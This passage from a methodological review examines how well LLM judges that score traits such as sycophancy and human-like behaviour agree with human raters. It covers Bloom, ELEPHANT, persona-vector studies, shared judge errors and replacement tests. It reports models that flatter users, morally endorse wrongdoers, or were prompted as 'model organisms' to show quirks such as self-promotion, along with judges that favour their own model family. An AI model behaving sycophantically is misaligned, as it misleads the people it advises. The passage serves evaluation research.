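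The post describes the human labelling as independent of the judge's scoring. It doesn't report how many people labelled the transcripts, whether more than one person read each transcript, or whether they knew which model had produced it. Without overlap between labellers, nobody can tell whether 0.86 is close to the agreement two people would reach. The result applies only to Bloom's judge, not to the one in Petri, a companion tool that explores a model's behaviour more broadly.

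### Models that researchers told to misbehave

Bloom has also been tested without human labels, by comparing its scores for model organisms and ordinary models. It gave the model organisms higher scores for nine of ten quirks, with self-promotion as the exception. This comparison checks the whole test, including the scenarios and the simulated user, whereas the 40 labelled transcripts check only the judge.

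For each quirk, Gupta and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a Claude model to show it. They ran 50 conversations with that model and 50 with the same model without the instruction, and repeated this three times. They hid the instruction from both the judge and the model that played the user, so neither could use it to identify the version. Giving Bloom example transcripts of the quirk made no noticeable difference.

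The experiment is partly circular because it used the same written description to tell the model how to behave and to tell Bloom what to look for. It shows that Bloom can detect a model that follows the description, but not that the description captures the trait well. If the description of flattery had covered only compliments, the model organism would have given compliments, Bloom would have found them, and the test would have passed without covering subtler kinds of flattery.

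Telling two models apart is also much easier than measuring how often a behaviour occurs. In Bloom's report on a quirk called "contextual optimism", 24% of the model organism's conversations scored 7 to 9, and 60% scored 1 to 3. The model may have ignored its instruction most of the time, the scenarios may have given it little reason to be optimistic, or the judge may have missed many cases. Each would produce the same percentages, so someone would have to read the transcripts to find out which happened.

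Ordinary models are also an imperfect standard of comparison. Bloom's reports describe significant flattery in the ordinary model and worrying levels of emotional bonding in 40% of its conversations. These may be real tendencies or false alarms. In either case, the two models could still get clearly different scores if the judge flagged the model organism more often. Model organisms are therefore best used as an early check, before anyone spends time on human ratings.

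### A larger check on sycophancy

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, collected far more human labels for each behaviour than any study above. Their test, ELEPHANT, covers how models answer requests for personal advice. They treat sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image someone wants to keep up in front of others.

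ELEPHANT divides sycophancy into five behaviours:

- emotional validation, which comforts the user without any criticism
- moral endorsement, which tells users they are in the right when they are not
- indirect language, such as hedged suggestions in place of plain advice
- indirect action, such as recommending deep breaths to someone who needs to leave a bad relationship
- accepting the framing, which means answering a question without challenging a doubtful assumption in it

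GPT-4o labels each answer as showing a behaviour or not. To check it, three people labelled 150 answers for each behaviour, 750 in all. GPT-4o had labelled half of each sample "yes" and half "no". The raters were "students and researchers familiar with the project". They did a pilot round, discussed their disagreements, and then worked independently.

For every behaviour, GPT-4o matched the majority of the three raters on more than 83% of the answers, with a kappa of at least 0.65. For 83% of 150 answers, the 95% interval is about 77% to 89%, much narrower than for the pairs about Alex. The sample is also a harder test because it isn't limited to extreme cases.

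The raters agreed with one another to a similar degree, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.63. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance like Cohen's but allows more than two raters. The similar scores don't show that GPT-4o is as good as a human rater, because GPT-4o was compared with the majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than one person.

If each rater were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, two raters would agree on 82% of the answers, for a kappa of 0.64 when half of the answers show the behaviour. A judge that was also right 90% of the time would agree with the majority on 88%, for a kappa of about 0.76. On these assumptions, a judge with a kappa of 0.65 would be right about 85% of the time, slightly less often than a single rater. The comparison is rough because 0.63 and 0.65 are the lowest values across the five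 behaviours and may come from different ones.

Even so, the judge was probably accurate enough to support the study's main comparison. GPT-4o found emotional validation in 76% of the models' answers and 22% of answers written by people. If 17% of its "yes" labels and 17% of its "no" labels were wrong for both groups, the true figures would be about 67% and 32%. The gap would shrink from 54 percentage points to about 36, which is still large. The result would be less secure if GPT-4o made more mistakes on one group's answers than on the other's.

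The human labels don't show whether the five behaviours amount to sycophancy. Like GPT-4o, the raters judged whether an answer used indirect language, for instance, not whether it was sycophantic. One answer that ELEPHANT counts as indirect praises a user with social anxiety for recognising their progress, then offers strategies that "might help". Some readers would just call this answer kind. GPT-4o also labelled 60% of the human answers as accepting the user's framing, so the behaviour is common in ordinary advice. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare models with people and treat the difference as the sign of excess.

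For moral endorsement, they also used judgements from people outside the project, taken from 4,000 posts on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They treated the verdict in the top comment as the correct answer. In one post, a user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins. The top comment blamed the user, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up commendable and blamed the park.

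When the forum had found the user at fault, the models sided with the user in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. In one version of the test, the model gave only a verdict, so the researchers could score the replies without a judge.

The forum's verdicts are independent of the researchers, but they come from one group of internet users with its own standards. A model might also side with the user because it is lenient towards everyone. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this leniency from sycophancy, using 1,000 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides. A lenient model with a consistent view of the conflict should not tell both people they are in the right. The study scores these pairs without a judge, but uses GPT-4o and ELEPHANT's rubrics for three other behaviours.

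### Do users notice what the judge measures?

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested whether the behaviours their judge models counted affected how people saw a chatbot. Their test covers 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as expressing empathy, claiming to have a body, or describing a childhood. One language model plays a user and talks to the chatbot for five turns. Three judge models from different companies then label each of the chatbot's messages for 13 of the behaviours, and a count of words like "I" measures the last one.

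The researchers had people check three parts of the test. They report that each judge agreed with human raters on the labels about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and sometimes better. The main text gives no figure for either kind of agreement, and a judge could meet this standard even if the raters hardly agreed with one another. The researchers do report that precision, the share of a judge's labels that people confirm, was above 85% for most of the behaviours.

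High precision doesn't show how many cases the judges missed. In pilot tests, the judges raised fewer false alarms when their prompts contained only examples of what did not count as the behaviour, so the researchers used such prompts. But a stricter judge may miss more real cases. In a study of how often chatbots seem human, missed cases would make the behaviour look rarer than it is.

In the second check, crowdworkers read 290 conversations and rated both the simulated user and the chatbot for human-likeness on a five-point scale, with three people rating each conversation. The simulated user averaged 4.46 and the chatbots 3.47. Few studies check this part of a test, and the scores suggest that the conversations were reasonably natural. But the simulated user was compared with chatbots, some of which may have mentioned that they were AI systems, so its high score doesn't prove that real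 users write the same way.

For the third check, 1,101 people talked to either a highly human-like version of a chatbot or one that showed few of the behaviours. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people's impressions of the chatbots matched the test's results, in both their direct answers and less direct measures. These people weren't using the judges' rubric, so their reactions are evidence that the rubric describes something users notice. None of the other studies here tested this with people who had talked to the model.

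The experiment compared two extremes, much like the pairs of texts in the steering studies. A large difference in behaviour changed how people saw the chatbot, but slightly more empathy might not make a chatbot seem more human. Comparing two versions also can't show which of the 14 behaviours made the difference. A sycophancy test could use the same design, with people asking a more flattering and a less flattering model for advice. The researchers would need to ask about honesty as well as satisfaction, because people may enjoy flattery without recognising it.

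### The results side by side

The results in the table are on different scales. Guessing would give 50% agreement on the pairs of answers and on ELEPHANT's balanced samples, but a correlation of 0 on Bloom's transcripts. The pair tests have the highest agreement rates partly because they contain the easiest cases.

| Study | What people rated | Raters | Precautions described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
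| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 120 and 190 pairs of short texts, four traits | Two people, not described | None | 91% agreement for each person |
| Izawa and colleagues | 60 pairs of answers, six traits | Three non-native English speakers | Random order and sides, both texts coherent | 93% agreement |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts, twelve behaviours | The researchers | Labelled independently, after the judge's design was final | Correlation of 0.86 for Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Sonnet 4.5 |
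| Cheng and colleagues | 750 answers, five behaviours | Three people familiar with the project | Independent labels, equal numbers of "yes" and "no" from the judge | Over 83% agreement, kappa of at least 0.65 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Chatbot messages, 13 behaviours | Human raters, plus 1,101 users in a separate experiment | Three judges from different companies | Judges agreed with people about as well as people did with one another |

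## Does a validation carry over to another judge, trait or model?

Because checking a judge against human ratings takes time and money, researchers often cite an earlier check instead of running their own. But each check tested one judge on particular traits, using answers from particular models, and the result may not hold when any of these changes, even if a new judge gives scores similar to the old one's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes this point about small judges that researchers run on their own computers. Well-known studies have found that strong models judge much as people do, but this doesn't show that smaller models do too.

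### Three traits compared, 53 reported

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits and tested them in two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits concern how a therapist behaves, eight concern teaching young children, nine concern AI agents carrying out tasks, and the other 19 are general, such as sycophancy and humour. Earlier studies used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, which they could run themselves.

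Nobody compared gpt-oss-20b's scores with human ratings. Zeng and colleagues relied on an earlier human check of GPT-4.1-mini, and compared the two judges on evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Both judges scored the same steered answers from a third model. Their scores started at comparable levels and rose with steering in a "qualitatively similar" way. Zeng and colleagues report no correlation, agreement rate or average difference between the judges' scores, and claim only that gpt-oss-20b is good enough for exploratory work.

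That may be enough to show that steering increases a trait, but the paper's main results depend on the scores themselves. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if it averages at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Moving the 70-point cut-off to 65 or 75 changed none of the labels, so a judge that scored everything five points too high would have produced the same labels, but a larger error, or one that affected only some traits, might have changed them.

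The three traits in the comparison were also poor stand-ins for many of the other 50. All three are undesirable and were steerable in Qwen3-8B. Suppose gpt-oss-20b gave about 80 to any clear and helpful answer, whichever good quality it was scoring. Resourcefulness, adaptability and trustworthiness would all look natural, and a comparison on evil, hallucination and sycophancy would not reveal the problem. All nine agent traits did come out as natural in both models. This is quite plausible, since companies train these models to be good at tasks, but an overgenerous judge would have produced the same result.

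A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked each of the 17 therapist traits as desirable or undesirable, and these marks matched the natural and steerable labels for 16 of them. But the psychologist rated the traits, not the models' answers. A judge that gave high scores for any desirable trait would match the psychologist's marks very well.

Other evidence also suggests that a judge's agreement with people varies with what it is scoring. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), one judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. The gap could be partly chance, since there were only 198 answers. Still, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey from another field, sensibly recommends a separate human check for each quality a judge scores.

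The two judges in the 53-trait study also produced their scores differently. GPT-4.1-mini's score was the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, while gpt-oss-20b's was the single number it wrote. If a judge has a 60% chance of writing 0 and a 40% chance of writing 80, the first method gives 32 and the second gives 0. The earlier human check therefore did not test the new judge or its scoring method.

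In the main study, gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers. Seven of the general traits were natural in its answers, compared with three in Qwen3-8B's. This gap could come from the judge's bias toward its own writing or from a real difference between the models. The two models had the same six natural therapist traits, which is some evidence against a large bias. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that only an independent judge could rule out this bias.

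### How much agreement survives a chain

Suppose judge A gives the same yes-or-no verdict as people on 91 of 100 answers, and judge B gives the same verdict as A on 90 of them. How often B matches people depends on where the disagreements fall:

| Where B differs from A | B matches people on |
|---|---|
| Only on answers where A matched people | 81 of 100 |
| On answers unrelated to A's mistakes | About 83 of 100 |
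| On all nine answers where A differed from people, and one other | 99 of 100 |

In the first row, A disagrees with people on nine answers and with B on ten others, so B disagrees with people on 19. In the last row, B matches people on all nine answers that A got wrong and differs from them on one that A got right. A third judge that matched B on 90 answers might match people on only 71.

Even the 81 is guaranteed only if both comparisons used the same answers, which they rarely do. People may have checked A on obvious cases, while the researchers compared A with B on ordinary ones. If the trait is rare, the comparison of A with B is even weaker evidence, because B can match A on most answers by never flagging the trait.

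Correlations lose strength along a chain too. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If people correlate with A at r₁, and A correlates with B at r₂, the correlation between people and B must lie within this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With correlations of 0.86 and 0.90, the formula gives 0.774 ± 0.222, or about 0.55 to nearly 1. If both correlations were 0.70, the range would be −0.02 to 1, so B's scores might be uncorrelated with people's. The formula also works for Spearman's correlation, which is a Pearson correlation between ranks. Both correlations must still come from the same answers.

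Without a figure for how well gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-4.1-mini, readers can't even work out a range for the 53-trait study.

### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Feng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that their scores didn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini. Across ten traits and four steering strengths, the three judges' average scores never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100.

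Feng and colleagues reasonably argue that three companies with different training methods are unlikely to produce judges with the same quirks. But the argument is much weaker against mistakes that all three judges make, because judges can agree by making the same mistakes as well as by being right. If two judges each give the wrong verdict on ten of 100 answers, they agree on 80 when they are wrong about different answers and on all 100 when they are wrong about the same ten. Each judge is 90% accurate in both cases.

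*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges share mistakes on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, unrelated errors would coincide on 0.64% of the pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, so when one of these judges was wrong, another usually was too.

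Using different companies didn't help. Across six leading models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.42 when they came from different companies and 0.40 when both came from Google. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an effective number of independent judges:

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

GPT, Claude and Grok had an average error correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Ten judge set-ups built from five smaller models had a lower error correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The formula describes how much separate evidence the judges provide, not how accurate they are.

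Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because good judges would all disagree with a wrong key. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the key, the error correlation among the smaller models hardly rose. But wrong labels would matter more for the leading models, which made few errors.

In a different task, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges found a contradiction where there was none. Trait judges could likewise share a tendency to label any warm answer sycophantic.

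Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges scoring with rubrics also agreed with one another more than with people. They suggest that the judges may all read rubrics too literally, miss conventions that human raters take for granted, share habits from training, or avoid giving top marks, but their data can't separate these causes. Nobody has measured error correlations for the three judges in Feng and colleagues' study, so the 1.4 figure suggests only that those judges might be worth fewer than three independent ones.

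Feng and colleagues' comparison also reports only averages, so the judges could disagree about individual answers without this showing in the results. For example, a judge that gives every answer 50 has the same average as one that gives half the answers 0 and half 100.

Their human check is much stronger evidence. Three experts rated 200 answers from 1 to 5, without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's scores. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with theirs. Each trait had only 20 answers, spread from strongly suppressed to strongly amplified, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The answers came from questions adapted from a personality questionnaire, while the main trait scores used generated questions and a separate rubric for each trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers still have to assume that the judge works as well with those questions and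 rubrics.

### When the answers come from another model

A judge can also make different mistakes on different models' answers. Fine-tuning often changes both a model's writing style and its character. Suppose researchers check a judge against human ratings of an ordinary model's answers, then fine-tune that model on cheerful customer-service chats. If the judge scores cheerfulness as flattery, the model's sycophancy score will rise even if its advice is as honest as before. The first check would not have revealed this error if few of the answers were cheerful.

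Human checks sometimes cover only one model. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, all 198 answers came from GPT-4o mini, so the correlations don't show how well the judge rates answers in another model's style.

Morabito and colleagues used their blind human ratings to test for this kind of bias directly. Some participants had worked with GPT models and others with Claude models, so the researchers could compare GPT-5's scores with those of the three human raters for each family. These were the average scores, out of 5:

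| Model family | GPT-5's score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.15 |

(The second gap is 0.15 instead of 0.16 because of rounding.)

GPT-5 rated both families higher than people did, and the gap was 0.18 points larger for its own family. This difference was not statistically significant: if the gap were really the same for both families, a difference at least this large would appear in about 7% of samples (p = 0.07).

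A non-significant result doesn't rule out bias. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.38, so the data fit a bias of 0.36 as well as they fit no bias. If the true difference were 0.18, a study of this size would give a non-significant result more than half the time.

A bias of that size would matter in a comparison between the two families. In this sample, the GPT models led by 0.29 points in GPT-5's ratings but by only 0.12 in the human ratings, so more than half of the lead came from the judge.

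GPT-5's rankings also matched people's more closely for Claude's work (a correlation of 0.48) than for GPT's (0.18). Only the Claude correlation was statistically significant, and Morabito and colleagues advise more caution about the GPT results. But this doesn't show that GPT-5 was better at ranking Claude's work. The p-values are consistent with about 27 participants per family, and with a sample that small, a gap this large between the two correlations would occur by chance roughly 23% of the time.

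The possible bias makes little difference to the study's main conclusion that people's expectations of a model did not affect the quality of their work. Each group of participants contained equal numbers of GPT and Claude users, so any favouritism affected all the groups equally. But favouritism could skew a trait test that compares a GPT model directly with a Claude model.

Researchers who want to show that a judge treats two models alike should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the threshold were 0.1 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, not just include zero.

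### When to ask people again

A new judge doesn't always require new human ratings. If researchers have kept the answers that people rated, they can run the new judge on those answers and compare its ratings directly with the human ones. This takes little effort and avoids the uncertainty of relying on a chain of comparisons. It works less well if the researchers also used the same human ratings to improve the new judge's prompt.

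Changes to the trait, the questions or the model being tested produce answers that nobody has rated, so old ratings are much less useful:

| What has changed | Can researchers reuse the old ratings? | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, its version or its way of producing a score | Yes | The new scores against the old human ratings |
| The rubric | Only ratings from people who had just the trait's name | The new scores against those ratings, plus new ratings from people using the new rubric |
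| The trait | No | New ratings for that trait |
| The questions | Not for the new answers | New ratings of a sample of answers |
| The model being tested, including a fine-tuned version | Not for the new model | Blind ratings of answers from each model in the comparison |
| Only the number of answers | Yes | Nothing new |

Researchers with 53 traits to test may not be able to run a full human check on each one. They could start with traits unlike any that people have already checked, and with those whose scores support the main conclusions.

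Researchers can also edit answers so that only the trait changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) did this for exaggerated scientific claims, for example by removing a cautious phrase, and found that judges were much better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at detecting relevant ones. For sycophancy, someone could take an honest answer about the bakery, delete the warning about savings and keep the friendly tone. If the score hardly changes, the judge is probably measuring something other than sycophancy. Passing this test wouldn't show that the judge's scores match people's, but a judge that fails could be ruled out before anyone collects human ratings.

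Researchers who can't run a new check can limit their claims to what people did check. *ProactBench* (2026) states that its human ratings tested GPT-5.4 as a judge, not the other companies' judges it also used. It had only about four rated answers for each combination of model and situation, so it gives no separate kappa for each model and claims only that the judge is accurate enough for overall pass rates.

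## When can a model judge replace a human rater?

When human raters disagree, for example about whether an answer is sycophantic, a model judge can't agree with all of them. Researchers therefore compare the judge's level of agreement with people to the level people reach among themselves, which is called the human ceiling.

### Below the ceiling and above it

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, tested language models on written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Their judge, a Brazilian model called Sabiá-4, decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric, for instance whether an answer about muscles mentioned two particular proteins. Two reviewers independently made the same yes-or-no decisions for 200 criteria:

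| Pair | Same decision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers | 189 of 200 | 0.82 |
| First reviewer and judge | 179 of 200 | 0.69 |
| Second reviewer and judge | 174 of 200 | 0.64 |

The reviewers disagreed with each other on 11 criteria, so the judge had to disagree with one of them on each. But these counts also imply that the judge contradicted both reviewers on 18 of the 189 criteria on which they agreed, and human disagreement can't explain those errors. In most of its errors, the judge accepted a criterion that the reviewers rejected. Santos and colleagues prefer this leniency to excessive strictness, but in a trait test it would produce false alarms.

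In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a judge that seemed to exceed the ceiling. They tested how well models look up data to answer financial questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the attempts from 1 to 5. Six people worked in pairs to check three of the measures, using 30 attempts per measure. Each pair rated one model's attempts without knowing which model it was.

| Measure | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between the judge and their average |
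|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the lookups | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Logic of the steps | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The human figures are Krippendorff's alpha and the judge's are weighted kappa, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The judge was below the ceiling on relevance and logic but well above it on the quality of the final answer, where the result seems to suggest it was a better rater than the people.

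### Why an average is easier to match

Much of the judge's advantage probably comes from comparing it with an average of human scores. In two of the three pairs of raters, one person scored the final answer 0.8 points higher on average than the other. A judge halfway between two such people would differ from each by 0.4 points and match their average exactly. Cao and colleagues give the same explanation for their result.

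Like the majority vote in Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy check, an average also cancels some individual errors. Suppose each person's score is the right score plus an unrelated random error with variance σ². The variance of the difference is then:

- σ² + σ² = 2σ² between two people
- σ² + σ²/2 = 1.5σ² between a third person and the average of those two

A judge whose errors are as large as a person's would agree with the average of two people's ratings better than the two people agree with each other. If their agreement is 0.57, a third equally good rater would reach about 0.64 with their average. That accounts for about half of the gap between 0.57 and the judge's 0.72 agreement with the average. The rest could be chance, because with only 30 attempts the 95% confidence interval for 0.72 is roughly 0.49 to 0.86 if we treat it as a correlation.

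A fair test has to compare the judge and a person with the same group of other people.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test. At least three people rate the same answers, and researchers then follow these steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each answer, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the left-out person does. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of remaining raters who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it is √(average squared difference from their scores), where smaller is better.
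2. Calculate ρ(judge), the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and ρ(human), the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(human) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers such as students, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
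4. Repeat this for every rater, using a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
5. Divide the judge's wins by the number of raters. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test in step 3 uses this formula:

t = (ρ(human) − ρ(judge) − ε) / (s/√n)

n is the number of answers. To find s, researchers assign each answer 1 if the person does better, −1 if the judge does better, and 0 if they tie, then take the standard deviation of these values. The judge wins if t is far enough below zero.

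In this invented example, three raters and a judge decide whether each of 100 answers is sycophantic. The last three columns show who is closer to the other two raters when we leave out A, B or C:

| Verdicts | Answers | A or the judge? | B or the judge? | C or the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 76 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Only the judge differs | 8 | A | B | C |
| Only A differs | 8 | Judge | Tie | Tie |
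| Only B differs | 4 | Tie | Judge | Tie |
| Only C differs | 4 | Tie | Tie | Judge |

Whichever rater we leave out, the judge does at least as well as that rater on 92 answers. A does at least as well as the judge on 92 answers, and B and C each do so on 96.

If the raters are crowdworkers, ε is 0.1 and the p-values are 0.007 for A and 0.043 for both B and C. All three are below the usual 0.05, but those for B and C do not meet the stricter threshold, so the judge beats only one of the three raters and fails. If the raters are trained students, ε is 0.15 and every p-value is 0.001 or lower, so the same judge with the same verdicts beats all three.

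The allowance, ε, matters just as much with real data. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every judge failed when ε was below 0.05, and almost every judge passed when it was above 0.3. Researchers should choose ε before seeing the results and explain their choice.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The dataset closest to a trait test contains replies to questions from queer teenagers, rated by experts on ten qualities such as sensitivity and openness. The results on this dataset show that a model can pass when the qualities are combined but fail on some of them individually. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed on the combined qualities. When the researchers tested each quality separately, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on five other qualities, and none passed on the other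 four.

The standard version of the test needs at least 30 answers. With an allowance of 0.2, most of the best judges passed with fewer than 100 answers, while an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy check would be large enough, since three people rated 150 answers for each behaviour, but Feng and colleagues' 20 answers per trait would be too few.

### Passing by never finding the trait

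This test has a serious flaw for rare traits, because a judge can pass without ever detecting the trait. For example, if three experts agree on all 100 answers and label 10 of them sycophantic, a judge that never flags anything ties on 90 answers and loses on 10, whichever expert we leave out. The gap between ρ(human) and ρ(judge) is 0.1, within the experts' allowance of 0.2, and t is −3.3, so the judge beats all three experts despite missing all 10 sycophantic answers.

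Something similar happened with ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources. For 89% of the summaries, most raters gave the top score, and a small Mistral model also gave it to most of them. On this measure, Mistral did at least as well as a left-out expert 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models. But across all four measures in the dataset, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores.

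Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each answer by the inverse of how common its majority verdict is. In the sycophancy example, each sycophantic answer would then count nine times as much as each of the others. The judge would do at least as well as an expert on only half of the weighted total, so it would clearly fail. Researchers who test for rare traits should use this weighted version and also report the judge's sensitivity.

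### When different people rate different answers

Crowdworkers often rate a few answers and leave, so there may not be three people who have rated every answer. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the earlier test to this situation. Each answer still needs at least three human ratings, but they can come from anyone.

The researchers draw a bootstrap sample of the answers and pick three human ratings for each. They then make a copy of this panel in which the judge's rating replaces one of the three. Next, they calculate alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel, and work out:

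adjusted gap = mixed alpha − human alpha + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The last term is the largest acceptable loss of agreement, set at a tenth of the existing disagreement. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The process is repeated many times (300 in the paper's experiments), and the judge passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps is above zero. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because it is meant to show that the judge is not worse by more than a set margin.

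In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, the test accepted most of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters: 88% with 100 items and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. At the same rate of false acceptances, it accepted more of the good judges than the earlier test did.

The researchers also tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). That rose to 95 (47%) when the researchers counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge. The 35% is the safer figure because trying several methods on the same ratings gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

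Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed when rating opinions in restaurant reviews, but none did for persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. The loneliness dataset had a human alpha of 0.90, but the best result for a mixed panel with the standard prompt was 0.61. A judge may therefore be unable to do a task even when people do it consistently.

Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice, because most of the judges that passed with 300 items needed 70 to 150 on average. Collecting more ratings would not help a judge that is worse than the raters.

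The test also becomes less meaningful as human agreement falls, because the acceptable loss grows. A judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes did when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement on some traits may be lower than that, as it was among Röttger and colleagues' annotators when they had only a short definition to follow.

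### When disagreement is legitimate

Both tests use the raters' shared view as the standard, but some answers may have no single right verdict. For example, two raters may disagree about a reply that lavishly praises a decent poem because one defines sycophancy more broadly than the other.

Researchers usually combine several ratings of an answer into one "gold label", such as the majority verdict, and measure how often the model judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items may not have a gold label, because the item or the rubric is ambiguous or because raters disagree for principled reasons.

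Averaging can even produce a score that nobody would defend. Suppose four people give the poem reply 10, 10, 90 and 90 for sycophancy. A judge that gives it 50 is 40 points away from everyone. If we leave out any one rater, that person's typical difference from the other three, by the formula in step 1, is 65 points. The judge therefore beats every rater, even though none of them gave its score. This follows from a theorem by Calderon and colleagues, who prove that the best possible judge in their test always gives the average score or the majority verdict.

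Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with legitimate disagreement:

- Guerdan and colleagues offer a framework for checking judges without gold labels, and analyse how measures of a judge's performance relate to each other when researchers collect and combine ratings in different ways.
- Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to answers that even one person flags, or to raters from groups that a trait particularly affects. This makes sense for hate speech, where a single rater from a minority may notice what the others miss.
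- Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group of raters, or rejecting a judge that makes the panel much more consistent than people are, since such a judge conceals real differences of opinion.

The way researchers collect ratings could make a considerable difference in a trait test. They could ask raters to mark every verdict they find reasonable, and count the judge as wrong only when few people would accept its verdict. The judge could then call the poem reply either sycophantic or not without being marked wrong, but calling the flattering bakery answer honest would count as an error.

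Omar and colleagues ran separate tests on chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they divided the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which pooling had hidden. But these three failures all rest on the same group's ratings, so they are not independent evidence that judges misrepresent that group.

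The rule that rejects a judge for being too consistent measures how much disagreement remains in the panel, but not whose views the judge reflects.

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness and doesn't need to be preserved. Researchers can look for this by having people rate some of the answers again a few weeks later. Raters who often change their ratings are probably careless or unsure. If raters are consistent but still disagree with one another, they probably have different ideas of the trait. Replacement tests also work better for raters with a detailed rubric than for raters given only the trait's name. With name-only raters, researchers may first have to decide whose idea of the trait they want to measure.

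### What a judge can pass without

A judge can pass either test without measuring the right trait. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters. For example, if the judge and the raters all use the faulty sycophancy rubric based on praise, the judge can pass even though the trait test measures warmth instead of sycophancy.

The Brazilian exam study by Santos and colleagues has a similar gap. Sabiá-4 wrote the rubrics from the official answers, then graded the models with them, and was also one of the 21 models tested. The reviewers used the same rubrics, so their high agreement doesn't show that an examiner would have chosen those criteria.

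A pass also means less when the raters are careless, because a judge can outperform them more easily. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to describe their raters, report how well the raters agreed, and use a smaller allowance if agreement was low.

Even with good raters and a good rubric, these tests replace only one rater at a time, whereas researchers who adopt a judge usually replace all of them. In the example with three raters, the judge contradicted all three on 8 of the 100 answers. If those were honest answers that the judge flagged for sounding warm, it could be acceptable as one of three raters and still be wrong about how a model compares with a warmer one when it is the only rater.

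## How many human ratings are enough?

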